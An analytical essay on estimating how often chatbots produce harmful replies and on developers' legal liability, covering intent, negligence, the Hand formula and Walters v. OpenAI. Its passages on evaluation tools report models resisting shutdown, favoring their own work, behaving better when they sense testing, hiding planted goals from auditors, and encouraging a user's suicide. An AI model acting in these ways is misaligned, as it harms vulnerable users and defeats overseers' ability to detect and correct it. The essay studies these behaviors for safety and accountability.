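Anthropic's *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) produces a number that looks more like a rate. It works in four stages. One model studies a description of the behavior, invents scenarios that might bring it out, and acts out each scenario with the target model, playing the user and any tools. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The "elicitation rate" is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

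The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviors: encouraging delusions, favoring their own work when judging, resisting shutdown, and carrying out sabotage when explicitly instructed to. They ran three sets of 100 conversations per model for each behavior. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human ratings on 40 conversations. In another test, the researchers instructed models to show ten odd traits, and Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones for nine of the traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

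Bloom may use prompts that users are unlikely to send, but its judge can flag unrealistic conversations. In a test for self-favoring judgments, removing the flagged conversations slightly raised the rate of such judgments, so unrealistic scenarios weren't inflating it.

The rates Bloom measures can still differ greatly from those in ordinary use. In 40% of one set of conversations, an unmodified Claude model showed a worrying degree of emotional engagement with the user. That is more than a thousand times the rate at which Williams and colleagues found GPT-5.4 encouraging emotional dependence in live use. The models and definitions differ, but much of the gap must come from Bloom's choice of scenarios, which often featured isolated and vulnerable users. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they generally don't know how common a behavior is in ordinary use.

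Bloom's comparisons between models are more reliable than its rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored itself least under nearly every setting the researchers tried, although the order of the other Claude models changed considerably with how much reasoning the evaluating model did. A developer could reasonably use Bloom to check whether an update had made a model's behavior worse, but multiplying its rates by the number of users would be a mistake.

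### Searches from 2026

*BLOOM-WILT*, a successor to Bloom, shows how much these scores depend on the strength of the search. It outscored Bloom in 30 of 32 pairings of four small models with eight behaviors. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100%. The stronger search also changed which models looked safest. But it steers the model's replies as well as the prompts, so the 100% score doesn't measure how often the unaltered model would encourage self-harm.

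The paper argues that an example of a harmful output is more useful to a developer than the probability of one, because the developer can inspect the example for a cause and train the model against it. That seems right for an engineer fixing a fault, but someone deciding whether the model is safe enough to release also needs the probability.

In July 2026, Transluce followed its earlier searches with *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalog of more than 1,300 patterns of strange behavior by six open models. A single user message can trigger each pattern, and many of the messages look ordinary. A model called Inkling made a sexual advance to someone who had asked how to clean grout. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian.

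Another example is much closer to what happened to Vidhay Reddy. A seriously ill user asked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B how to help the family that was paying for his care. The model told him the loving thing to do was to end his life. It then gave him a crisis line number and explained that feeling like a burden is a symptom of depression. A search for openly abusive replies could easily miss this one, because its tone is compassionate throughout.

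The researchers sampled many replies to the prompts in each pattern to estimate how often the behavior occurred. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%, so a user who sends one of these prompts has a far greater than one-in-a-billion chance of seeing the behavior, but it is unknown how many people send them. The catalog probably contains few outputs that are rare on every prompt, because the researchers could only record behaviors that appeared during their search. It therefore can't establish whether Gemini's message to Reddy was an extremely unlikely draw or a fairly likely reply to an unusual conversation.

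Searches also turn up outputs that the judge has wrongly flagged as harmful. An early version of the WeirdChat judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm, and people had to review the results and tighten the criteria over several rounds.

### Finding the wrong things

A search can find a harmful output that no user will ever see, because nobody would write the prompt. If a prompt always gets an abusive reply but people send it only once in 10²⁰ messages, a developer answering a trillion messages a year would expect to see that reply once in 100 million years. Restricting the search to natural language makes such findings less likely but doesn't eliminate them.

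A search can also miss a common behavior. Bloom, for example, would have missed calculator hacking before anyone had thought to describe it. Gupta and colleagues suggest first using Petri, another Anthropic tool for more open-ended exploration, to discover behaviors, and then using Bloom to measure them. Even so, *BLOOM-WILT* notes that a scenario the investigating model can't imagine will go untested.

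Whether a test detects a trait can depend on which model acts as the investigator. One of the odd traits in the Bloom tests was growing more cheerful as a conversation went on. The model with this trait scored about six points higher than an ordinary model when other models played the user, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. Someone who had used only GPT-5 might well have concluded that the trait wasn't there.

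A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Gupta and colleagues repeatedly saw this awareness in three recent Claude models and Grok 4.

### What a found or missed example proves

Researchers can measure how often a search fails by planting a fault in a model and looking for it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator agent examined a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal, and found the goal 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, so the search still failed more than half the time.

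Suppose we think there is an even chance that a model has some fault, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is:

P(fault | nothing found) = P(fault) × miss rate ÷ [P(fault) × miss rate + P(no fault)]

| Chance of finding a fault that exists | Probability of a fault after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 13% | 47% |
| 42% | 37% |
| 95% | 5% |

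If a search works only 13% of the time, finding nothing barely changes our opinion of whether the model has the fault. A developer could rely on finding nothing if it knew that the search worked 95% of the time, but that figure is hard to establish. *AuditBench* (2026) found that success at uncovering hidden behaviors varies greatly with how researchers trained the model to have them. A search that reliably finds planted faults may therefore do much worse on faults that arose by accident. A planted goal is probably harder to find than a tendency to insult people, but nobody has measured by how much.

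The developer learns far more from a single confirmed example. It shows that the fault exists, so the developer can no longer truthfully say it had no idea its model could do this. Which other outputs the developer should have foreseen depends on how we describe the fault. "The model sometimes gives bad replies" is too broad, since every developer already knows that, and the exact wording is too narrow, since the next user will get different words. For the Qwen example, a sensible description is that the model may encourage suicide when a user feels like a burden to others. Anyone who has read that reply should expect others like it, but would have no particular reason to expect sexual remarks about cleaning grout.

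A developer might fairly respond to the vampire story that the prompt was too strange to matter, but this is a claim about frequency, which the developer can check. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change an elicitation probability by orders of magnitude, so an odd prompt may have a much more ordinary equivalent that elicits the harmful output just as often. The developer can reword the prompt, draw a few hundred replies to each version, and count how many of its users' conversations are similar. If it does none of this, it has no basis for dismissing the example as too rare to matter.

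Publishing the findings also warns other companies. Chowdhury and colleagues offer WeirdChat partly as a guide to the faults that developers might inherit from the models they build on. A company that has launched a companionship app on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B since July 2026 could have looked the model up and found the suicide example, with the prompt needed to reproduce it. That company would find it hard to call such a reply unforeseeable, though whether the law treats a company as knowing what it could easily have looked up is a separate question.

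## Knowing that someone will be harmed without knowing who

Suppose a developer estimates that its model will give about three abusive replies a day, but can't name anyone who will read them. The developer has statistical knowledge, which means knowing that an activity will almost surely harm someone without knowing whom or when. Individualized knowledge means knowing that an act will probably harm a particular person. A driver who speeds towards a man on a crossing has individualized knowledge, while a car manufacturer has only statistical knowledge that its cars will hit pedestrians. Most people would call the driver a criminal but not the manufacturer, although the manufacturer's cars kill far more people. An AI developer would obviously prefer to be judged like the manufacturer.

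### Why near-certain knowledge counts as intent

A man hides a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on his cargo. He has nothing against the passengers and would be glad if they all survived, but he knows they won't. Criminal law still treats him as a murderer. Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, being practically certain of the deaths is enough. He accepted them to get the insurance money, which seems about as bad as wanting them.

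Tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, does much the same. The standard American definition of intent comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body. It doesn't bind courts, but they often follow it. Under section 1, quoted in CALI's *Intent*, a chapter of an online casebook for law students, people intend a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it, or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". If you toss a ball in the air and know that it will almost certainly land on someone asleep on the grass, you intended to hit that person. CALI adds that the rule is practical, because it is often easier to establish what people knew than what they wanted.

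Penalties depend on how the wrongdoer's fault is classified. Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, describe the usual ranking. Intentional wrongdoers, including those who were practically certain of the result, are the most culpable, followed by reckless ones, who consciously run an unjustifiable risk, and then negligent ones, who run an unreasonable risk without noticing it. More serious kinds of fault bring heavier punishments and punitive damages. Simons (2006), in *A Restatement (Third) of Intentional Torts?*, notes that someone who causes physical harm intentionally or recklessly is also liable for a wider range of consequences than someone who causes it negligently.

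To be liable for an intentional wrong, a person may only have to intend a consequence less serious than the injury that follows. In *Villa v. Derouen*, a Louisiana case in CALI's chapter, a man sprayed gas from a cutting torch between a co-worker's legs and gave him second-degree burns. The man said he had only wanted to get his co-worker's attention, and the jury found that he had committed no intentional wrong. The appeals court reversed the verdict and awarded $174,307. The wrong was battery, which required him to intend only the contact, and he must have known that his co-worker would feel the gas.

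A message like the one Gemini sent Vidhay Reddy would more likely support a claim for emotional harm than for battery, which requires physical contact. The draft rule that Simons quotes covers anyone whose "extreme and outrageous conduct" intentionally or recklessly causes severe emotional disturbance. A developer who recklessly caused such harm could therefore be liable without intending it, if releasing the model was outrageous enough.

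### The builder, the railroad and the knife-maker

The definition of intent is ambiguous because the consequence could be either that a particular user reads an abusive message or that some user does. The first is very unlikely on any given query, but a developer that expects three such cases a day can be 95% sure that there will be at least one on a given day.

The broader reading would make nearly every large business an intentional wrongdoer. Suppose that one kitchen knife in 10,000 eventually causes a serious cut. A workshop that sells 1,000 knives has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such cut, while a factory that sells a million identical knives expects 100. On this reading, the factory would intend the cuts its knives cause and the workshop would not, even though the knives are the same.

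Comment e to section 1 of the Restatement rejects this reading and gives three examples. Someone who commissions a high-rise can confidently predict that the work will seriously injure some of the builders. A railroad company can be sure that its trains will injure a significant number of people over the years, and a knife-maker knows that some customers will cut themselves. The comment concludes that none of them intends those injuries. It would apply the substantial-certainty test only when the person who acts knows that the harm will fall on one specific person, or on somebody in "a small class of potential victims" in much the same place. According to the comment, the test becomes less persuasive as the victims' identity becomes vaguer, the period longer and the chain of causes more complicated.

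Simons thinks the drafters' criterion is sensible: "not perfect, but it is a good start". He thinks a manufacturer isn't liable for battery or any other tort just because it knows that some customers will be hurt, though it may still be liable for a badly made product or a missing warning.

The small-class test is imperfect. Someone who tips a barrel of poison into a city's reservoir to save the disposal fee, practically certain that it will kill one of the million residents, seems as bad as the man with the bomb, even though a million people are not a small class. Thirty miners in one pit are a small class in a localized area, and over forty years the owner of even a well-run mine may be nearly certain that one of them will die, but few people would say that he intends it. The number of potential victims and their distance from one another seem to be proxies for something that matters more.

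The criterion is also awkward to apply to a chatbot. Its users are scattered around the world, but each conversation involves one person, and the developer's software reads what that person writes.

Statistical knowledge can have legal consequences even when it falls short of intent. The companion Restatement on product liability, quoted by Simons, notes that manufacturers choose how much to spend on quality control, knowing that a predictable number of flawed products will reach customers. That choice therefore involves "an element of deliberation about the amount of injury", which the Restatement gives as one reason for holding manufacturers liable without proof of fault. A developer that accepts a certain rate of harmful replies is deliberating in much the same way, usually with better figures.

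### Simons's two principles

Simons defends the distinction more fully in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He contrasts a driver who goes through an intersection aware that he will probably hit a pedestrian with someone who goes ahead with a large construction project, confidently predicting that it will injure workers. The law judges the driver much more harshly, and Simons thinks this is right for two reasons.

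Culpability ordinarily doesn't rise when someone imposes the same kind of risk many times, whether by repeating an act or by exposing more people. Suppose a courier firm's careful drivers make 100 million trips a year, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. The firm should expect about ten deaths a year. No single trip is wrong, and it would be strange if 100 million blameless trips added up to ten intentional killings. If the drivers were all reading their phones, each trip would be reckless and the firm would be much more culpable, but it would still be guilty of many instances of recklessness, not of murder.

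The other is what Simons calls a special stringency principle, that knowingly imposing a highly concentrated risk on one person or a small group is much harder to justify than spreading risk thinly. Compare driving at a pedestrian, with a 90% chance of killing them, to imposing a one-in-a-million chance of death on each of 2.3 million people. The chance that somebody dies is 90% in both cases, and the thinly spread risk kills more people on average (2.3 rather than 0.9). But we allow many projects that impose thinly spread risks, and we would hardly ever allow anyone to drive at the pedestrian. Hurd and Moore similarly argue that we can justify high-rise buildings and higher speed limits even though they put lives at risk, but can't justify intentionally killing someone for the same benefits.

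There are good reasons to be stricter with the driver than with the builder. The driver can brake and lose only a few seconds, but the builder can eliminate the risk only by not building. The pedestrian also gets nothing in return for being hit, while the builder's workers at least get wages for taking a small risk. That difference matters on the ex ante view of fairness.

### The objection that statistical victims are real people

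In *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling disputes the moral basis of the distinction between statistical and identified victims. The people counted in a forecast of three deaths are as real as anyone else, even though we don't know their names yet, and she sees no good reason to give them less protection from being knowingly killed than people we can name.

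To test this, suppose the builder learns that a worker called Tom will fall from the ninth floor on Tuesday. He can save Tom for the price of a day's wages, so sending him up would be monstrous. Most of the difference from the case where he doesn't know who will die is that he can now prevent the death so cheaply. But suppose he learns only that Tom will die at some point if the building goes up, whatever precautions anyone takes. Many of us would feel that he now has to stop, although the expected number of deaths is the same and all he has learned is a name. Heinzerling seems to have a point here, because if Tom's death is a good enough reason to stop, it is hard to see why the death of an unknown worker just like him wasn't.

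The distinction is therefore easier to defend when the extra knowledge lets someone prevent the harm. It also concerns how seriously we judge the person who took the risk, and doesn't show that the victims have no claim. Hurd and Moore discuss *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railroad employee helped a man carrying fireworks onto a moving train, and Mrs. Palsgraf was injured in the accident that followed. Judge Cardozo thought the railroad could have wronged her only if its employee's act had carried a foreseeable risk to her. Hurd and Moore reply that a railroad can owe everyone in the world a duty not to injure them, and so owe it to her personally. Even Cardozo's view wouldn't help a developer much, because its own users are the people whom a bad reply most obviously endangers.

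Simons makes exceptions to the principle that repetition adds no culpability, including one for risks that are extremely unjustifiable to begin with. The owner of the sweet factory who won't replace his faulty machine is an obvious candidate. His victims are scattered across the country, so their deaths wouldn't count as intended under comment e. But he kills about a hundred people a year to save the price of a machine, and we can condemn him as severely as if he had known who they would be. Criminal law allows this judgment, since the Model Penal Code also treats a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life.

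Simons's other exception is for people who repeat their conduct defiantly. Answering another 3 billion messages tomorrow is defiant only if the developer does it despite something like a complaint, a court order or a warning from its own engineers. A developer that sets aside a report of abusive replies and carries on is worse than one that has never had such a report, even if their models fail equally often.

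### Three people a model might harm

If each reply has a one in a billion chance of being abusive, someone who sends the chatbot ten messages a day next year has about a 1 in 274,000 chance of getting an abusive reply that year. However good its forecast is, the developer can't identify in advance who will get one, because its knowledge is statistical.

Suppose a model confuses a journalist with the fraudsters he writes about, and tells 20% of the people who ask about him that he is a convicted fraudster. If ten people ask each month, the chance that at least one of them reads the accusation is 89% in a month (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and 99.9% in three months. The developer doesn't know about the error until the journalist complains.

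The journalist's complaint changes what the developer knows, although the model and the odds stay the same. Hurd and Moore argue that risk depends on "what the person making the assessment knows", so from the developer's point of view the same model can pose a remote risk to him one day and a near-certain one the next. Lawyers call this kind of complaint "notice". The developer can check it within minutes by asking the model about him a hundred times, which should produce the accusation about twenty times. The developer then knows that its model is substantially certain to keep accusing a particular person of a crime, which is what section 1 requires even with the limit in comment e. Defamation law largely treats the false accusation as the wrong, so it hardly matters that the developer can't predict which reader will believe it.

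A complaint gives the developer notice but not quite knowledge, because a real fraudster might complain too. The developer has to find out whether the accusation is true and may need time to correct the model. It could block all replies about the journalist in the meantime, though that would also affect anyone who shares his name. But it can't reasonably leave the complaint unread. If someone strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it, American criminal courts generally treat them as if they knew it.

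Finally, suppose the developer's software has flagged a user's conversation for signs of suicidal thinking. Each further reply has a 2% chance of being harmful, and the conversation runs for another forty replies. The chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. If one harmful reply in ten would seriously injure someone in this state, the chance of an injury is about 8%. The developer knows that this particular user will probably get a harmful reply, but the user is far from certain to come to harm. Letting the conversation continue unchanged is therefore closer to recklessness than to intent. Since the developer could easily switch to a more cautious model or show a crisis line, an 8% risk would be very hard to justify.

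Flags are often wrong. If only one flagged user in five is in crisis, and the others face no such danger, the chance of a harmful reply falls to 11% and the chance of an injury to about 1.5%. A harmful reply is then no longer probable, but the risk is still thousands of times that for an ordinary user.

| Person | Chance of a harmful output | Developer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Any one future user | 1 in 274,000 a year | Statistical |
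| Journalist, after his complaint | 89% a month | Individualized, and nearly certain within three months |
| User in a correctly flagged conversation | 55% in that conversation | Individualized, but uncertain |

The developer is most certain that someone will be harmed when the users are unknown, but this is also when it can do the least for any one of them.

### When statistical knowledge becomes individualized

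The main weakness in the comparison with knives and railroads is that a chatbot developer's software processes every message before answering it, while a knife-maker isn't there when a customer's hand slips.

Transluce found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged a seriously ill man to end his life because he felt like a burden. Suppose a company has built a companionship app on this model and knows from the finding that some of its users will express similar feelings. At first this knowledge is statistical, and the people at risk may be spread over fifty countries. When a user writes that his family would be better off without him, and the software flags the message as dangerous, the company can single him out before it replies. It doesn't need his name to handle his message differently. A detector can turn statistical knowledge into individualized knowledge in this way thousands of times a day.

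The software may have raised the flag without any person seeing it. Courts normally attribute to a company what its employees learn in their work, but it is unsettled how far this extends to what its software detects. A company that built a detector and ignored its alerts would have a weak claim to ignorance. The claim is better if the company never built a detector, which unfortunately discourages companies from building them. Courts can counter this in negligence cases by considering whether a careful company would have built one.

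A developer can also learn only so much from one harm. Hurd and Moore point out that when we blame people for what they knew or risked, the harm they caused has to be of the type they had in mind. The journalist's complaint gives the developer notice that its model will probably falsely accuse him of more crimes, and perhaps other reporters who cover trials, but not that it will insult a student who is doing his homework.

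### Does dividing a harm into tiny risks remove blame?

Simons holds that repeating a risk adds no culpability. On this view, a developer whose chatbot handles 3 billion messages a day isn't more culpable than one whose chatbot handles 3,000 merely because the larger chatbot is sure to hurt somebody. By the same reasoning, developers shouldn't escape blame because a harm is divided into many small risks. At any scale, blame depends on whether the risk on each query was justified, and even a tiny risk can be unjustified.

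Suppose each reply has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is one cent per reply, so a filter that reliably prevented it for a hundredth of a cent per reply would be worth a hundred times its cost. The ratio is the same over 3 billion replies, where the filter would cost $300,000 and prevent an expected $30 million of damage. A developer that leaves the filter out is at fault on every query, even though the odds of harm on each one are low. Scale would matter if the precaution were a one-off repair, because a developer with more users has less excuse for not paying a fixed cost.

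The special stringency principle gives the dilution argument some support. Spreading a risk over millions of strangers is less bad than aiming the same chance of a death at one person. A developer can fairly say that it is less culpable than someone who wrote Gemini's message and sent it to Reddy, because the developer's risk was spread over many people. It would lose this defense if the risk fell mostly on a few.

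When all the queries concern the same person, that person bears all the risk, even if the odds per query are low. If the developer cut the rate of false accusations against the journalist from 20% to 1%, but he became famous and 200 people a month asked about him, the chance of at least one false accusation a month would still be 87%. Simons's two principles seem to conflict here, since repetition adds no culpability but concentrated risk does. The conflict largely disappears because the developer decides once whether to leave a known fault in place, rather than deciding separately for each query, and that one decision makes it very likely that the journalist will be defamed.

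## What counts as reasonable care when some harm is certain

A developer that knows its model will harm someone can still argue that it took reasonable care. This fourth premise of the dilution argument has the strongest legal support, because negligence law doesn't require anyone to prevent every injury. According to Lawfare, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty, breached it through carelessness and so caused the injury. Airlines and hospitals hurt people every year without necessarily being careless. The same could be true of a developer that expects three abusive replies a day, depending on what else it could have done and how burdensome that would have been.

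### The Hand formula

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. He proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the probability in this formula is the amount by which the precaution would lower it.

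Suppose each query has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a $1 million loss, perhaps because one reply in a million is harmful and one harmful reply in a thousand does that much damage. The expected loss is 10⁻⁹ × $1,000,000, or a tenth of a cent per query. A filter that prevents the loss for a twentieth of a cent per query is worth its cost whether the model answers a thousand queries or a trillion, because the filter's total cost and the total expected loss both grow in proportion to the number of queries.

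For a one-off repair, by contrast, the developer has to spread the cost over all the queries the model will answer. If retraining the model would remove the same risk for $10 million, it would pay for itself only beyond ten billion queries ($10,000,000 ÷ $0.001).

| Queries answered | Expected loss | Cost of filter | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1 million | $500,000 | $10 million |
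| 10 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| 1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million | $10 million |

At 3 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would pass ten billion queries in over three days, while a company answering a million queries a day would need 27 years. When a precaution has a fixed cost, reasonable care therefore requires more of a company that operates at larger scale. Beyond 20 billion queries, the repair is cheaper than the filter.

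Testing is also largely a fixed cost. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has this fault, and a test would certainly find the fault if it exists. If the model will answer 1.1 trillion queries in a year, the fault would cause about $1.1 billion of damage and the repair would cost $10 million, so the test is worth up to about $109 million. A company with a billion queries a year that found the same fault would buy the filter, saving a net $500,000, so the test is worth only $50,000 to that company. If thousands of such companies build on one developer's model, none of them can justify a thorough test alone, but the developer can, because the test would benefit all their users.

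The developer won't know the probability exactly. If its estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the repair might pay for itself after anywhere from one billion to a hundred billion queries. At its 2025 volume, ChatGPT would handle that many in between eight hours and 33 days, so the uncertainty hardly affects the decision. The small company would take between about three years and 270 years.

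The cost of a precaution also includes what users lose. With one harmful reply in a million, the imperfect filter described earlier blocks about 1,010 harmless replies for each harmful one it catches. At the losses assumed here, each catch prevents $1,000 of damage on average. So even if the filter costs nothing to run, it is justified only if losing a harmless reply costs the user less than about 99 cents. That is probably true of most replies, since the user can usually ask again, but it is less clear for a reply about a drug overdose.

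### Can a calculation show that anyone was careful?

Helmreich and Pritchard argue in *Against the Odds* that a low probability of harm can't show that a very large company took care. An ordinary truck driver who keeps the odds of a crash low can reasonably expect not to hit anyone today. A company with thousands of trucks expects to injure people even if the odds on each trip are low, so those odds don't show whether it tried to avoid injuring them.

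Helmreich and Pritchard illustrate this with two bus companies whose brakes fail in a rare combination of temperature, air pressure and humidity, which affects at most one ride in 10,000. Safer brakes would cut profits nearly in half, and they assume that the risk is just low enough to pass Hand's test. One company, Breakout, buys a car service with better brakes and finds that bus accidents bring the service more customers. It keeps running the buses in the hope of more accidents. The other, Flakeout, learns that its researchers may have found a way to replace the brakes at no cost, but its board refuses to hear them. Helmreich and Pritchard conclude that the test is unreliable because both companies pass it, even though Breakout wants to hurt people and Flakeout doesn't care whether it does.

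A defender of cost-benefit reasoning, such as the legal scholar Barbara Fried, can reply that due care means making the right tradeoff, whatever the company privately hopes. A sadist who becomes a dentist and treats patients properly isn't negligent. The law could also treat the injuries Breakout hopes for as intentional.

Flakeout seems to fail Hand's test after all. Listening to the researchers is itself a precaution, and it would take the board an afternoon. If there were even a small chance that the free brakes worked, the expected benefit would far exceed that burden. A developer that refuses to read a report of abusive replies is negligent for the same reason, even if it later turns out that nothing could have been done.

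Helmreich and Pritchard's harder case is a surgeon who takes a pill that keeps her alert at all times except for about two seconds a week, when she blacks out. The pill prevents more mistakes than the blackouts cause, but they think she would plainly be negligent if she blacked out during an operation and injured the patient. They also cite a 1962 decision in which a court found a ship's captain at fault for not searching for a missing sailor, although the captain argued that there was no reasonable way to save him. In their view, care requires an effort to avoid harming anyone, and good overall results can't replace that effort.

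The pill example is less decisive than they suggest. Much of our discomfort probably comes from knowing that the surgeon could take further precautions, such as having a colleague beside her who can take over. If no such precaution existed and the pill prevented more injuries than it caused, a patient choosing between two otherwise identical surgeons should choose the one who took it.

Helmreich and Pritchard call the required effort an "effortful stance". People have this stance if they either reasonably expect not to harm anyone or are working to remove whatever makes that expectation unreasonable. The truck driver has it because he will brake if a pedestrian steps out. One objection is that head office can't brake for him and knows that some of its trucks will hit people. This objection is weaker for a chatbot developer, whose software can intervene before the user sees a reply.

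Helmreich and Pritchard extend the stance to large companies by measuring risk by how much the world would have to change for the harm to happen, which they call modal risk. Winning a lottery is very improbable but modally close, because it needs only a different ball to come up. Breakout could fit brakes that fail in half as many weather conditions, or install a warning system that detects the dangerous weather and stops the bus safely. Even if either option left the same number of accidents, Helmreich and Pritchard think only the warning system would lower the modal risk, because with it an accident would require something to go wrong.

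By this standard, lowering a model's temperature or training it to be abusive less often resembles the better brakes. Abusive replies become rarer, but the software can still produce one without malfunctioning. A filter that checks replies before users see them resembles the warning system. Helmreich and Pritchard's example of unacceptable risk is a snack that kills the one person in a million who has an undetectable gene. They argue that a firm selling this snack accepts the deaths because it does nothing meant to prevent them.

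This account explains why people are angrier at a company that has budgeted for a certain number of injuries than at one whose safety system broke down. It is less useful for choosing between precautions. If extra training would cut 1,000 harmful replies to 100 and a filter at the same price would cut them only to 700, a developer that chose the filter to show effort would let 600 more harmful replies through. Helmreich and Pritchard acknowledge that lowering the odds may sometimes do more good and don't claim that their kind of care is always morally best.

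Scale creates another difficulty for the view that a company must revise a precaution once it fails at a regular, predictable rate, because its failures are then no longer remote possibilities. If a filter lets through 30 harmful replies a day, a large developer will know its failure rate within a week or so. On this view, the filter would count as due care only until the developer measured that rate. This seems too harsh as a rule for liability, but it is sensible as a working habit because it leads the developer to investigate each failure instead of accepting it as an expected loss.

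### Foreseeing the type of harm

Negligence law limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, so the third premise matters here too. But courts generally require only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unforeseeable explosion burned him badly. Britain's highest court held that he could recover damages, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play with them.

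In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) applies similar reasoning to physical injuries caused by AI agents. Abungu thinks it would misallocate responsibility to treat an injury as unforeseeable because the path to it was new, complicated or obscure. Almost every long reply is new in its exact wording, so a rule that required developers to foresee the wording would excuse them almost every time.

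People injured by an AI system may find negligence hard to prove. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, considers people who rely on AI in their work, such as a doctor using a diagnostic program. Suppose the program is wrong about one patient in a hundred. The doctor can expect about ten wrong results among her next thousand patients, but she can't tell which patients will get them, so it is hard to say what she should have done differently for the patient who was harmed. Selbst expects injured people to lose such cases regularly.

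Unlike the doctor, who meets patients one at a time, the developer decides how the program behaves for all of them and can change its error rate. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld has made a related proposal for self-driving cars. Because the same software drives every car in a fleet, he would judge it by the whole fleet's performance. If a fleet killed 50 people over a distance in which human drivers would have killed 100, some of those 50 deaths would still involve mistakes that no alert human would have made. A court that looked only at one such crash would probably call the driving careless and miss that the software had halved the number of deaths across the fleet.

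Judging the fleet as a whole helps a developer with a good overall record and hurts one that dismisses each failure as a fluke. But a good average can hide a specific fault. A fleet that kills half as many people as human drivers might still fail to recognize wheelchairs, and its makers shouldn't escape blame if they could have fixed that cheaply. Selbst raises a similar concern about how a system's statistical errors are distributed.

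Chatbots also have no obvious human benchmark. We could compare Gemini with a tutor, who would almost never tell a student to die but couldn't help hundreds of millions of students for almost nothing. Comparing it with rival chatbots is easier, but every company in the industry might be careless. The fairest comparison is probably with the same chatbot plus one more precaution, which again means applying Hand's formula.

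Rane (2026) argues that foreseeability also depends largely on the developer's own investigations, because harmful AI behavior often differs from human behavior in unexpected ways, so people can't predict it by instinct. But the companies best able to investigate have the least incentive to do so. A court could reply that a careful developer would have spent a good deal investigating a harm with an expected cost of $1.1 billion a year.

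### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia court considered some of these questions in the first American decision to examine a chatbot's false statements in detail. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT couldn't open the link. It gave some warnings, then invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had a copy of the real lawsuit. He confirmed within 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it.

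OpenAI's *Opening Brief ISO MSJ* (2024), filed to support its request for judgment without a trial, says that Riehl and Walters both re-entered the same inputs word for word the next day and could not reproduce the error. The accusation may therefore have been a rare output. But if each of them tried once, two attempts without the error can't rule out a probability as high as 78% that those inputs would produce it. Neither the brief's account nor Walters's admission that he knew of no repetition shows how rare the accusation was. Re-entering the inputs a few hundred times would have been much more informative.

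Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. In her May 2025 order, quoted at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, Judge Tracie Cason replied that this would be strict liability, meaning liability regardless of care. Under his theory, she wrote, a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every mistake, however hard it had tried to prevent them.

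The judge was right that a company isn't careless just because it knows its system will err. Walters needed to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and OpenAI hadn't, but he offered no evidence of one. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters didn't challenge that testimony. The court therefore never had to decide whether a cheap filter for accusations against named people would have worked, or how often ChatGPT made such accusations.

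Even an industry leader can be careless. Goldman, a law professor, points out that OpenAI is big enough to set the standard courts would judge it by, while smaller companies may struggle to meet that standard. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

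OpenAI also won on two other grounds. First, a reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT invented things and had seen its warnings, wouldn't have taken the accusation as fact. Second, Walters admitted he had suffered no harm, and he had never asked for a retraction. The warnings partly support the other side, though, because they show that OpenAI foresaw this type of error. Thyagarajan reports in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* that OpenAI's terms of use attributed incorrect output to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning".

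As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI argued that nobody there knew about the statement before Riehl saw it. If that were always enough, a developer could hardly ever lose to a public figure, because no employee reads replies before users do. NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* describes a brief that a legal clinic filed in the case. The clinic agreed that general knowledge of errors isn't negligence, but warned against a rule that would leave people with no remedy when a company knows that its model keeps repeating the same false accusation.

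The decision comes from one trial court and does not bind courts in other states. The law firm Haynes Boone lists situations the decision leaves open, including cases where many people read the statement, somebody believes it, the victim notifies the company, or the victim can prove a financial loss. Inforrm, a media law blog, adds that warnings may protect companies less as people come to trust chatbots more.

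### Later defamation cases

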